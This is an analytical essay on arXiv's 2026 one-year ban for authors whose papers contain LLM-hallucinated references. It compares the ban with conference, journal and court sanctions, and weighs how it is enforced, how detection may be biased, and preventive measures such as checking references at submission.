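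ACL, the main conference on language technology, was harsher. In 2026 it rejected the more than 100 accepted papers in which its organisers had found fake references, although some of the authors might already have made travel plans. Software had flagged the references, and human experts then confirmed that the works didn't exist. Unlike arXiv, ACL treated such references as a violation whether a person or an LLM had produced them. The authors can resubmit their papers through the normal process, and ACL announced no ban on them in its statement. The society's general policy is milder for papers already in print. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) mentions public corrections or, "in rare cases", retraction.

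NeurIPS was more lenient in January, when its board declined to treat papers as invalid just because they contained incorrect references. Jessica reported that an outside analysis had found at least 53 accepted papers with hallucinated references. Under the 2026 handbook, hallucinated citations violate the conference's Code of Conduct. For breaches of a separate Code of Ethics, the handbook lists severe penalties such as revoking a paper's publication, informing the authors' institutions or imposing sanctions at future conferences.

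Another AI conference, ICML, can impose penalties that extend beyond a single paper. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, the organisers collect the names of people who violate ICML's ethics standards and may share them with other conferences and journals. ICML can also reject all of an author's submissions, but it introduced this penalty for abuses of peer review, such as submitting several related papers that don't cite each other.

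arXiv's ban is broader than a rejection, because it covers everything an author would have posted that year. But it isn't always worse. A student who loses an accepted paper at a leading conference may suffer more than one who has to wait a year to post preprints, since the second student can still publish. An author with nothing to post that year would barely notice the ban.

Journals tend to decide case by case. The British Educational Research Association (BERA) told Grove that suspected fakes require further scrutiny, "particularly when those errors are numerous". The editor may reject the article or ask the author for corrections, depending on how serious the errors are.

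The 19 papers that BERA removed are a weaker precedent than Grove's article suggests. Grove linked them to suspected AI-generated references, but BERA said that outsiders had manipulated the peer review, according to Times Higher Education's *Retractions ‘must be the start of AI slop clean-up’, says critic*. Seventeen of the papers came from one guest-edited section. BERA said it had "immediately launched an investigation" with its publisher, Wiley, when it learned of the concerns. Vainker, in *BERA's delusional, self-serving retraction statement*, complained that retracting a paper with 21 fake references had taken nine months.

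Retractions also have a different purpose. Sanders told Grove that they are "not intended as a punishment but as a correction of the literature". A journal may have to retract an unreliable paper even if its authors made an honest mistake, but the retraction doesn't settle whether anyone should stop them from posting another paper.

### The suspended lawyers

Grove also mentioned two US lawyers whom an appeals court suspended for six months after they repeatedly filed briefs with hallucinated references. The lawyers had done more than fail to check the references, although their shorter suspension at first makes arXiv's one-year penalty look very harsh.

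*LNU v. Blanche* (2026), a Ninth Circuit order of 3 June, describes an asylum case in which Mike Singh Sethi filed a brief citing two court decisions that never existed. Unlicensed law graduates wrote his firm's briefs, and no licensed lawyer had read the decisions they cited. Sethi told the court that the fakes were typographical errors and offered two real cases with similar names, neither of which supported his argument. When the judges asked his colleague William Rounds whether AI had caused the errors, he repeatedly denied it before conceding that it was possible. The judges also found invented cases in two of Sethi's other briefs.

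The court suspended both men from practising before it and fined them $2,500 each. It also ordered them to disclose for two years any use of AI in their filings, ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reported. The judges wrote that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the lawyers had admitted using AI and apologised when they first corrected the brief.

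Other courts have imposed financial penalties. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) describes a ruling that fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each and made them pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal. Their briefs contained more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations, though the court didn't expressly find that AI had produced them.

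An arXiv author can be banned for a year without lying to anyone, but the length of the ban is hard to compare with the length of a lawyer's suspension. A suspended lawyer loses work and his clients have to find someone else, while a banned researcher can keep doing research and publishing it in journals.

arXiv could still learn from the court's distinction between making an error and hiding it. Neither Dietterich nor Sigurðsson promised lighter treatment for authors who report their own mistakes. Suppose an author discovers a fake reference a week after posting her paper. She can upload a corrected version, but the original stays public, and drawing attention to it could cost her a year. She would be safer saying nothing. David had a similar worry about universities, telling Grove that they may retract less of their own bad research if retractions hurt their rankings. arXiv could avoid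 this problem by promising not to ban authors who correct a fake reference and explain it before anyone complains.

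## Whether the rule can be enforced, and enforced evenly

Authors who leave a fake reference in a paper face a ban only if someone at arXiv notices it, and usually nobody does. 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet, reported that nearly 300 volunteer moderators were handling about 1,000 papers a day in October, which left them no time to check every reference. Some critics therefore doubted that the threat of a ban would deter many people. Others expected arXiv to enforce the rule mainly against researchers without a famous name or employer.

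### How a case gets from suspicion to a ban

arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, CERN Courier reported in July, and readers can file a Code of Conduct complaint about a paper that is already online. Moderators can also notice something themselves. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, describe the screening in more detail. A moderator may find a title or abstract suspicious and open the PDF. Otherwise, software flags papers for features such as an unusual bibliography, formatting that resembles bullet points, or "authorship characteristics", and a moderator examines them more closely before making a decision.

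Readers need to know where to complain. Tuğrulcan Elmas told Dietterich on X that he had written to arXiv months earlier about an AI paper with hallucinated references, and he was clearly unhappy with the answer. Dietterich asked whether Elmas had filed a Code of Conduct complaint.

Once a moderator has found evidence, a section chair must confirm it before the ban begins, and the author may then appeal. arXiv's officials have described these steps in posts and interviews, but its written rules cover only some of them:

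| Step, as officials have described it | What arXiv's written rules provide |
|---|---|
| Software flags a paper | No mention of it |
| A reader complains | A confidential reporting form |
| A moderator finds evidence | Moderators evaluate each submission |
| A section chair confirms the evidence | A committee of staff, leaders or advisers decides whether someone broke the Code |
| arXiv bans the author for a year | Suspension for a "designated period" |
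| The author can appeal | An appeal may be possible, but not in every case |

The last row matters most to someone who has been wrongly accused. Dietterich told Nature that moderators will consider authors' appeals, but under the written rules, an appeal depends on the type of offence and on how much time the staff have. In those rules, arXiv also promises a written explanation of the violation in every case, so a banned author should at least find out which reference arXiv objects to.

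A moderator could also avoid the procedure by just rejecting the paper. That takes one decision, whereas a ban requires a second person's agreement, a letter and possibly an appeal. Dietterich doesn't make clear in his thread whether moderators have to refer every offender they find to a section chair. If they don't, many will probably just reject the paper because it's quicker.

### How many papers arXiv would have to deal with

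The audit *LLM hallucinations in the wild* gives the best idea of how many offenders there are. Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. The researchers searched for each reference's title in two large databases, used an LLM to remove references to non-academic sources, and looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

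Some references still matched nothing, but that was also true before ChatGPT, so the researchers treated the earlier rate as ordinary error and counted only the excess as hallucinated. On arXiv, the excess reached 0.39% of references in August 2025, or about 3,353 that month. Their estimate of 146,932 hallucinated references across all four collections in 2025 includes a projection for the last months of the year. They consider it conservative because they ignored spelling and formatting mistakes when matching references and counted only titles that don't exist.

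Nearly two-thirds of the August total came from the published papers in PubMed Central, although Times Higher Education described these references as coming from preprints.

The same audit suggests that about 3.7% of arXiv papers contained a hallucinated reference by 2025, based on the rise since 2020 in the share of papers with unmatched references. arXiv received about 30,000 submissions a month between March and July 2026. If that share has not changed since 2025, roughly 1,100 papers a month, or 13,000 a year, would contain a hallucinated reference, which gives a rough idea of the workload.

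Moderation was catching only about a fifth of arXiv's hallucinated references, though arXiv could presumably catch more by looking for them. arXiv can't use Zhao and colleagues' method to decide whom to ban, because it estimates how many unmatched references are hallucinated but doesn't identify which ones. Eight students tested the estimates by searching by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection, and the results were broadly consistent with the estimates.

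The *Lancet* audit by Topaz and his colleagues did try to identify individual fakes. They took biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, compared each reference with the official record for its identifier, and searched four databases for the suspicious ones. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives the share of papers with at least one fake:

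| Period | Papers with a fake reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The researchers found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. The system's precision was 91%, so about one in 11 of the references it classified as fake was not. Ella Flemyng, who heads editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, a publisher of medical reviews, told Retraction Watch that the findings were serious but that the team had given too few details of its methods.

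Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in just over three years. Much of the gap probably comes from the references that Topaz's team left out because they had no PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology noted. An invented paper is especially likely to lack one. Zhao and colleagues may also have counted some real but obscure references. Whatever explains the gap, arXiv will probably be able to prove far fewer cases than the statistics suggest.

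### Richardson's dilemma

Richardson, the research-integrity specialist at Northwestern, thinks arXiv has two bad options. If it bans everyone whose paper contains a hallucinated reference, its staff will have to judge thousands of cases a year and answer the appeals. He expects this work to be "quite onerous" even if arXiv pursues only a small fraction of offenders. But if it punishes only a few, he thinks authors will have little reason to change their habits.

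The first half of the dilemma is plausible. If each case took an hour, 1,100 cases a month would occupy about seven full-time employees. According to Avasthi (2026), who opposes arXiv's recent restrictions, arXiv was already dealing with almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026, and nearly 4,000 papers were waiting to go online in October.

Whether a few bans would deter anyone depends on how much a ban costs an author compared with checking. Suppose a bibliography that nobody has checked has a 30% chance of containing a fake. Let *d* be the chance that arXiv finds the fake and bans the author, and let *C* be the number of hours she would work to avoid a ban. By skipping the check, she risks an average loss of

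0.30 × *d* × *C* hours

Looking up 40 references at a minute each takes two-thirds of an hour, so checking is worthwhile for her when

*d* > (2/3) / (0.30 × *C*)

| Hours she would work to avoid a ban | Chance of a ban that makes checking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22% |
| 50 | 4.4% |
| 200 | 1.1% |

The 30% is invented, but the general result doesn't depend on it. Checking takes so little time that even a small risk of the penalty should make it worthwhile for someone who relies on arXiv. A computer scientist who posts all her work there might well give up five weeks to keep her access, and for her a 1.1% risk is enough. With 1,100 offending papers a month, arXiv could create that risk by acting on about 12 of them.

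Someone who needs arXiv for only one paper has much less to lose. Ten hours of checking would be worthwhile for them only if arXiv acted on about 240 papers a month. Richardson's dilemma is therefore serious for people with little stake in arXiv, but much milder for the established researchers who complained most about the rule.

Authors can respond only to the risk they perceive, though. An author who trusts her chatbot thinks it will almost never give her a fake reference, so the threat of a ban means little to her. The publicity in May may have helped such authors more than any ban could, by making them aware that chatbots invent references. A researcher who already knows about the problem may stop worrying if he never hears of anyone being banned.

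### Whether a few people cause most of the trouble

Abalkina, the paper-mill researcher in Berlin, was more optimistic than Richardson. She told Times Higher Education that there are "a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms", and that arXiv's penalty mainly targets paper mills rather than legitimate authors, who can appeal.

Dietterich's wording doesn't limit the penalty to paper mills, and the penalty is poorly suited to the papers they sell. arXiv bans the people named on the paper, who may be customers with no other plans to post there, and the mill can sell its next paper to someone else. The mill can also run its bibliographies through a reference checker, which would remove the evidence without improving the research. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv's own tools have a "short useful lifetime" because AI changes and users react to arXiv's measures.

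Bans should work better against repeat offenders. Topaz's team found 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025 that shared the same two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total. The papers covered subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria. If those two authors had been posting to arXiv, banning them after the first paper could have prevented the other ten.

If Nosek is right that a small number of people produce much of the AI slop, enforcement would be far more manageable. Dietterich made a similar point in October, writing in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) at 404 Media that "a relatively small proportion of authors" were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time.

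Zhao and colleagues appear to contradict this. They conclude that their data refute the "few bad apples" narrative, because hallucinated references are spread thinly over many papers. But they looked at how the fake references were distributed among papers, not among people, and one person could submit 20 papers with a single fake in each. Nosek and Dietterich were also discussing low-quality papers in general, and many of those may have only real references.

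The audit also compared last authors whose arXiv papers had hallucinated references with last authors whose similar papers had none. Before 2023, the first group had published 62.1% fewer papers. By 2025 they had caught up, after their output grew almost twice as fast as the other group's. This fits the idea that LLMs let inexperienced researchers publish a lot more, but they aren't flooding arXiv, since they have only caught up with their colleagues. There may well be a small group of prolific offenders and a much larger group who slip occasionally. Bans could remove the prolific offenders fairly quickly, but the occasional ones would still leave arXiv with more cases than it can handle.

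### Who is likely to get caught

Angel worried that the rule would be enforced selectively and become "a tool of silencing unconnected individuals". Dietterich conceded in reply that there were biases, which could come from the software that selects papers for scrutiny or from the moderators.

Karamanis made the same objection in more detail in a comment under the post by 4gravitons. He imagined a well-known professor who submits something sloppy and gets an email and a second chance, while a postdoc from a less connected institution gets a year's ban. He thought this would happen without anyone intending it, because "that's how discretionary enforcement always works". He argued that junior researchers and people who aren't native English speakers would be the most exposed and the least able to fight back.

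Karamanis offered no examples, and none could have existed so soon after the announcement. But arXiv's procedure could allow what he describes. Its software uses authorship characteristics, which Zhao and colleagues don't specify. If an unknown institution or a short publication record counts against a paper, moderators will look harder at the people he had in mind. Moderators can also choose between rejecting a paper and starting a case against its authors, and may be less comfortable starting one against somebody famous.

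Allowing complaints after a paper is posted might disadvantage famous authors. More people read their papers, so someone is more likely to notice a fake reference, and rivals have a motive to report it.

Even if arXiv enforced the rule evenly, it would probably ban junior researchers more often, because their papers contain more hallucinated references. The audit also found much higher rates in papers by one author or a small team than in those by large teams. So a list of banned authors with few professors on it wouldn't prove bias. A better test is to compare the share of offenders arXiv bans in each group. If it bans 5% of postdocs whose papers contain a fake reference but only 1% of professors whose papers do, Angel and Karamanis are right.

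This test would require finding offenders without relying on arXiv's software or on complaints. arXiv could have moderators check the references in a few hundred randomly chosen papers a year. This would show how many fake references the normal procedure misses and whose papers they are in, and would give data to the researchers whom Dietterich invited to study bias.

The rule will also affect some fields more than others. Dietterich told Nature that AI slop is most common in computer science, where authors are "the early adopters of LLM technology, and the earlier abusers of it". Enforcement may also vary between fields if section chairs disagree about what counts as incontrovertible.

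arXiv's 2025 restriction on review articles shows how unevenly a uniform rule can fall. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used two detection methods to estimate how many computer science papers were written by LLMs. Such papers were more common among reviews, but those outside the restricted category were almost six times as numerous. The restriction could also cost the "Computers and Society" category half its papers. The May 2026 rule has an advantage here, because it depends on what an author did and not on the kind of paper she wrote.

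### Detectors as a filter and as proof

Karamanis was especially worried about AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether an LLM wrote a text. He wrote that they often wrongly flag the work of people who write formally or in a second language. 4gravitons replied that arXiv would police only "really obviously dumb things" such as leftover meta-comments, not style. The Next Web likewise argued that arXiv could enforce the rule without building or buying a detector.

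But arXiv already used an LLM detector. Dietterich had written on X that "a standard LLM detection algorithm" identifies the papers that need scrutiny, but he didn't name the program or give its error rate. 4gravitons was right about what arXiv accepts as proof, and Karamanis was right that detectors could still affect who gets punished.

Suppose native speakers and non-native speakers each submit 1,000 papers, and 20 in each group contain a fake reference. A detector flags 30% of native speakers' papers and 60% of non-native speakers' papers, whether or not they contain a fake. Moderators check the references in every flagged paper and find fakes in six papers from the first group and 12 from the second. All 18 broke the rule, but a careless author in the second group was twice as likely to get caught. If arXiv treated the flag itself as proof, it would also punish 294 native speakers and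 588 non-native speakers whose papers had no fake reference.

Using a detector only as a filter therefore protects innocent authors from a ban, but it can still make enforcement unequal. Authors who struggle with English have good reason to ask an LLM to improve their text, and arXiv allows it. Even a detector that recognised such text every time would send their papers to moderators more often, because it measures AI use and not whether anybody checked the result.

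Karamanis gave no figures for how often detectors are wrong, but Zhao and colleagues found one kind of error. They used Pangram, a commercial detector, to score more than 127,000 arXiv abstracts. Scores for abstracts written before ChatGPT's release differed between subfields, because people in some subfields write more like an LLM. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting each subfield's pre-ChatGPT score when they compared fields. If arXiv's software makes no such correction, authors in those subfields will face more scrutiny because of their field's usual writing style.

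They also call text-based detection "inherently imperfect", and repeated their analysis with a second method. With both methods, subfields with more AI-assisted writing had more hallucinated references, with a correlation of 0.44 for Pangram and 0.36 for the second method. A detector is therefore of some help in deciding where to look first, but it can't show that any particular author was careless.

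A 4gravitons reader, masharpe, pasted Karamanis's comment about unreliable detectors into Pangram, which rated it 100% AI-generated. The reader found this funny whether or not it was true. Such a score is hard to use as proof because an outsider can't tell from it whether Karamanis wrote the comment himself. A hallucinated reference is much better evidence because other people can look for the work, although reference-checking software makes too many mistakes to replace a manual search.

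### No published count of bans

By early December 2026, no one had published a count of how many authors arXiv had banned under the rule, how many had appealed or how many had won. 澎湃新闻 reported in October that arXiv had banned "a batch" of authors over hallucinated references in May, but it gave no number and may have been describing just the announcement. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier in July that rejections had increased and that the number of papers held back for review had grown even faster, but neither figure would show how many people were banned.

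Without a published count of penalties, nobody outside arXiv can tell whether it has punished many offenders or few, let alone whether it chose them fairly. Secrecy also weakens the deterrent, because authors can only guess at their risk. arXiv could publish yearly totals of cases, bans and successful appeals for each section without naming anyone.

Researchers could look for a deterrent effect even without those totals. Zhao and colleagues' data stop in August 2025, nine months before the announcement. If they extended the audit to the end of 2026, they could see whether hallucinated references had fallen further below their earlier trend on arXiv than on bioRxiv. The comparison would help account for better LLMs, which should have reduced the number on both servers. But arXiv also tightened its endorsement rules in January and limited submissions in October, so it would be hard to attribute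 the whole difference to the ban.

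## Whether a preprint server should punish fake references or prevent them

ArXiv can catch only some of the authors who post fake references, so it might do better to keep the references from getting online. That would also suit critics who don't want a preprint server to police its authors, and those who expect banned authors to post the same work elsewhere.

### Whether the rule is gatekeeping

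arXiv had been turning papers away for years, and researchers had complained about it, before Amin, the former neuroscientist who founded a biotech company, wrote on X that the penalty was "how gatekeeping starts", as Wilkins reported. In *Submission to arXiv*, the mathematical physicist Baez (2022) described how arXiv had refused to list Philip Helbig's review of some basic problems in cosmology under astrophysics and tried to move it to general physics instead. Baez called this arXiv's usual way of keeping bad papers out of its more important categories, but he thought Helbig's paper was good.

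Some researchers avoid moderation altogether. On 14 May, the day of Dietterich's thread, the AI researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos (2026) wrote on X that he had lately been posting papers to GitHub, a website for sharing code. He liked that there was "no gatekeeping", that the paper was in the same place as its code, and that it went online immediately. He didn't mention the ban, and "lately" suggests he had started before it, so his post is better evidence of general impatience with arXiv than of a reaction to the rule.

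Matt von Hippel, the physicist who writes 4gravitons, gave the usual reply to the charge of gatekeeping. He wrote that arXiv has to limit spam and irrelevant content to remain useful, but that it isn't peer review and isn't meant to judge the value of papers. The ban is consistent with this, because a moderator can spot a chatbot's remark in a paper on black holes without judging the physics. An author who reads her paper carefully can also comply with the rule even if her conclusions are completely wrong.

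This reply doesn't work for the peer-review condition. Coelho, who blogs as luispedro, objected that making people go through peer review first "contradicts the whole concept of the preprint". He is right that the condition requires someone to judge the author's findings, even if a journal does it instead of arXiv.

arXiv could defend the condition as temporary supervision for people who have shown that they need it. But peer review is poor supervision for this particular fault, because most of the reviewers Xu and colleagues surveyed don't check references thoroughly. An author could get three papers accepted without looking up a single reference. arXiv could instead ask banned authors to supply a working link for every reference in their next three papers, wherever one exists. That would address the actual offence and leave the findings alone.

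Richardson told Times Higher Education that arXiv is in a "tricky situation". Its stated mission is to share research quickly and freely, and people expect it to host work that hasn't gone through the usual gatekeeping. But papers on arXiv also bring researchers status in computer science and AI.

If arXiv were only a repository, it could leave most of the checking to readers. If it also confers status, careless authors benefit from that status too, so arXiv has more reason to be selective. But losing access also does more harm in fields where arXiv confers status. An established researcher can expect colleagues to find a paper on GitHub, while an unknown student probably can't. Richardson called preprint platforms "an ongoing experiment" and expects researchers to keep debating how much verification they should do.

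### Whether banned authors will just post elsewhere

Khalil told Nature that arXiv was treating the symptom and not the root cause. Her prediction that banned researchers will carry on elsewhere was part of this wider criticism.

Dietterich replied that her prediction didn't justify hosting irresponsible work. That is enough to defend arXiv's own interests, since its readers and moderators benefit when a careless author leaves, wherever he goes. Other researchers benefit less, because a fake reference on another server can still end up in Google Scholar and other people's bibliographies.

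Dietterich also said that platforms need to work together to remove faulty references and other questionable LLM output. This would help other researchers, but if servers shared the names of banned authors, someone whom arXiv had banned wrongly might have nowhere to post. Servers could instead share lists of known fake references. Each server could then block those references without punishing anyone, and an author who had copied one from another paper would find out before posting it.

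Khalil's point about root causes is fair but limited. One likely cause is the pressure to publish. In ScienceAlert, Kovanovic cited a study in *Organization Science* that concluded AI tools, "amplified by existing publish-or-perish incentives", were leading to more rather than better research. But arXiv can't change how universities hire and promote people, so it can only deal with the symptoms.

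### Checking references at submission

Kovanovic would rather use AI to catch fake references. He wrote that current systems can check whether every paper on a reference list exists, and that a human can then look at anything suspicious. He didn't say when this should happen, but the obvious time is during submission, before the paper is public.

According to Tay, most reference checkers take a list the user uploads, look up each entry in open databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex, and report any mismatches. The seven false alarms in his test had ordinary causes. Some references had no DOI, so the program had to rely on the title. Others used the title of a different version of the same study. One left a word out of the title, giving "Cite Unseen" as "Unseen".

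False alarms like these would be a serious problem if moderators had to deal with them. If the average paper has 30 references, arXiv's 42,152 submissions in October contained about 1.26 million. Even at the 4% false alarm rate that Kim and colleagues measured for their own program, the nearly 300 volunteer moderators would get about 50,000 false alarms a month, or roughly 170 each.

Authors could handle false alarms much more easily. At the same rate, each paper would have one or two, and its author could clear them up in a few minutes by adding a link or correcting a title. The author would also get a chance to remove a fake reference before anybody saw it, including one that an LLM had added while formatting a correct list.

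Such a check could make the ban fairer. arXiv could show authors each reference it couldn't find and ask them to correct it or confirm that the work exists. An author who confirmed a non-existent work after this warning could hardly claim to have overlooked it. arXiv would have fewer cases to judge and better evidence in each.

However, a careless author could delete whatever the program flagged and submit the rest of the paper unread. The program would also miss fakes that are already in the databases, which Tay expects to become a bigger problem. And it wouldn't detect meta-comments or made-up data, which are among Dietterich's own examples. arXiv could catch some meta-comments by searching for typical chatbot phrases.

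Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the difficulty was "not the lack of possible tools" but the work of testing them and putting them into production, especially since they go out of date quickly. That is a good reason to be cautious about AI-text detectors, which have to keep up with new models. It applies less to reference checkers, because whether a cited work exists doesn't depend on which model an author used.

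### Building citations from database records

Von Hippel proposed changing how authors write references. He asked why physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, who nearly all know some programming, still type citations as free text. He would make each citation a link to a real paper and show authors a clear error message if the link didn't work. They could enter a few "special" citations by hand, presumably for sources such as unpublished manuscripts.

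This would prevent more errors than a check at submission would. If the database supplied the authors and title, an LLM couldn't attach three famous names to somebody else's paper. Old books, foreign articles and internal reports may have no database record and so need special citations, and a careless author could enter a hallucinated paper as one of these. But moderators would have far fewer references to check by hand.

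Getting people to use such a system may be harder than building it. Sylvain Ribault commented under von Hippel's post that Wikipedia already has a similar system, Cite Q, but most Wikipedia editors don't use it. If a work has no record yet, typing the citation is easier than creating a record. Von Hippel admitted that he might be naive, because clear rules always turn out to be more contentious than expected.

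Authors can already get part of the benefit from tools that fetch verified entries. Rao and Callison-Burch built one called clibib, which they describe in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. Given an identifier, such as a DOI or an arXiv number, it retrieves the publisher's own record without using an LLM. When models wrote an entry first and then revised it against this record, they made correct details worse 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.8% when they searched and revised in a single step.

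But such tools depend on accessible records. Rao and Callison-Burch tried to fetch entries for 1,131 versions of papers and got valid ones for 84.4%. The rate was 96.7% in quantum computing but only 49.4% in medicine, where many articles are behind paywalls. Using clibib is also voluntary, and the people who would benefit most from it are those who trust their chatbots and see no need for it.

### Real papers cited for claims they don't support

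The main gap in all these measures is that they can show that a cited paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. Authors misrepresent real sources far more often than they cite fake ones, so most bad citations would get through.

Tay explains why even careful AI search tools have this problem. A typical tool retrieves real papers and labels each one. The model then writes an answer that cites papers by label, and ordinary code checks that each label belongs to a retrieved paper. If one doesn't, the model has to try again. This makes it very hard for the model to cite a paper that doesn't exist, but the model can still attach one paper's label to a claim from another, or overstate what a correctly cited paper found.

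| Measure | What it would mostly prevent | What it would miss, besides misrepresented sources |
|---|---|---|
| Checking references at submission | References to non-existent works | Fakes that are already in the databases |
| Linking citations to database records | Non-existent works and invented authors | Fakes entered by hand as special citations |
| Fetching verified entries | Wrong or invented details | References by authors who don't use the tool |

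Some newer programs try to check whether a cited paper supports the claim it is cited for. Tay mentions SemanticCite, which reads the paper's full text and classifies the claim as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. That could help an author who wants a second opinion before submitting. But its verdicts would be a bad basis for a ban, because they are open to dispute and the program can't check papers it has no access to.

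Avasthi, an advocate of open science who says she drafted her post with Claude, proposes checking the research itself. She suggests that authors attach their data, code and version histories, and that arXiv give priority to papers whose claims readers can trace to such material. Software could then recalculate the statistics and check whether the figures match the data.

Her proposal would reveal some problems unrelated to references, but it suits experiments much better than mathematical proofs or theoretical physics, where there may be no data to attach. She also expects convincing fakes of this material to be hard to produce in bulk, which is less certain now that AI agents can write code and generate plausible data.

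### Whether hallucinated references will soon disappear

Miller predicted in June that hallucinated references would be gone within a few years or even months. If he is right, arXiv has created a severe penalty for a temporary problem.

Fake references will probably become much rarer, because models are improving and more of them look papers up instead of relying on memory. If the makers of ordinary chatbots add the kind of check in code that Tay describes, an author will have to make a deliberate effort to get a fake reference.

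Very recent papers may remain difficult for longer. Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5 with web search on AI papers that were all newer than its training data. It got 59.7% of the details right for papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026. They think search engines hadn't yet indexed the newest papers properly. These tests are from early 2026, and today's models probably do better, but a model can't retrieve a record that isn't in any database.

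Old fake references won't disappear when models stop inventing new ones, because authors copy references from each other. It is too early to say whether Miller's prediction of "months" was right, because the two largest audits, by Zhao and Topaz and their colleagues, end before he made it. "A few years" seems plausible for the leading models to stop inventing references, but too optimistic for fakes to disappear from the literature as a whole.

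The prediction is also a weaker argument against the ban than it first appears, because if fakes become very rare, hardly anyone will face the penalty. But arXiv would then lose its easiest way of recognising authors who don't check their work.

In the earlier example of 1,000 imaginary careless papers, 300 contained a fake reference. If better tools reduced that to ten, the other 990 would contain none, but their authors might be just as careless with the data. Readers who had learned to treat fake references as a warning sign might trust those papers more than they should.

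LLMs can already make unserious work look complete. Data & Society's *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance* describes a hike on which Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, discussed the problem with his son. The son asked an LLM on his phone how to publicize his "new theory of the universe". With a few prompts, he got an abstract, a complete paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv. If all the references in such a paper are real, moderators may have no grounds to act under the May 2026 rule.

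### The submission cap

On 1 October 2026 arXiv introduced a measure that requires no proof of carelessness. In every field, each person can now make at most two submissions per calendar month and have at most three active at any time. The submission cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so someone can still co-author any number of papers that other people submit.

Boboris explained in arXiv's announcement that there used to be a practical limit on how fast people could write papers, and that moderators restricted the few who went well beyond it. AI has made that limit uncertain. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI.

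arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, more than four times the 9,869 it had received in September 2016. It complained of "thin papers of narrow scope", of several papers carved out of one study, and of dense papers written by AI, as Gault reported. An author could produce any of these without a single fake reference. Dietterich added that the few authors who submit many poor papers can delay everyone else's "for days or weeks".

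The cap is much easier to enforce than the ban because a computer can check whether an author has exceeded two papers. But it treats a careful author with three good papers the same as someone with three bad ones.

The limit also works as a small penalty for poor submissions. Rejected papers count towards it, according to Avasthi, so an author whose paper a moderator rejects over a fake reference has only one submission left that month. This is about as close as arXiv comes to the speeding ticket Miller wanted, but it also applies to people who have broken no rule and whose papers a moderator considered unsuitable.

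### Researchers' responses to the cap

In *The arXiv limit*, the blogger telescoper (2026) called the reason for the cap "very clear" and the growth in submissions uncontrolled and alarming. But he expected large collaborations to get around the cap by having different members submit their papers. He also couldn't tell whether the cap covered revised versions of existing papers, which matters for anyone who needs to correct a reference after using up both submissions.

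Avasthi opposed the cap altogether. She pointed out that paper mills can rotate submitters as easily as honest collaborators can, so five people working together can still submit ten papers a month. She thought the cap would mostly hurt submitters such as a student posting thesis chapters or a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work. She also objected to arXiv's request for work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared", because she thought authors should decide when to share their results.

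Avasthi argued that if a small share of authors cause the problem, arXiv should aim its remedy at them. That is a good argument against the cap, but it also supports a rule like the one from May 2026, which affects only authors with a provable offence. The ban may be harsh, but careful authors can still post as much as they like.

The cap didn't stop the growth in its first month. Times Higher Education reported that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September. Submissions had jumped from about 30,000 a month in the spring and early summer to more than 40,000 in September, so the cap may have slowed the increase. But it may have had very little effect if most of the growth comes from people who submit only one or two papers a month.
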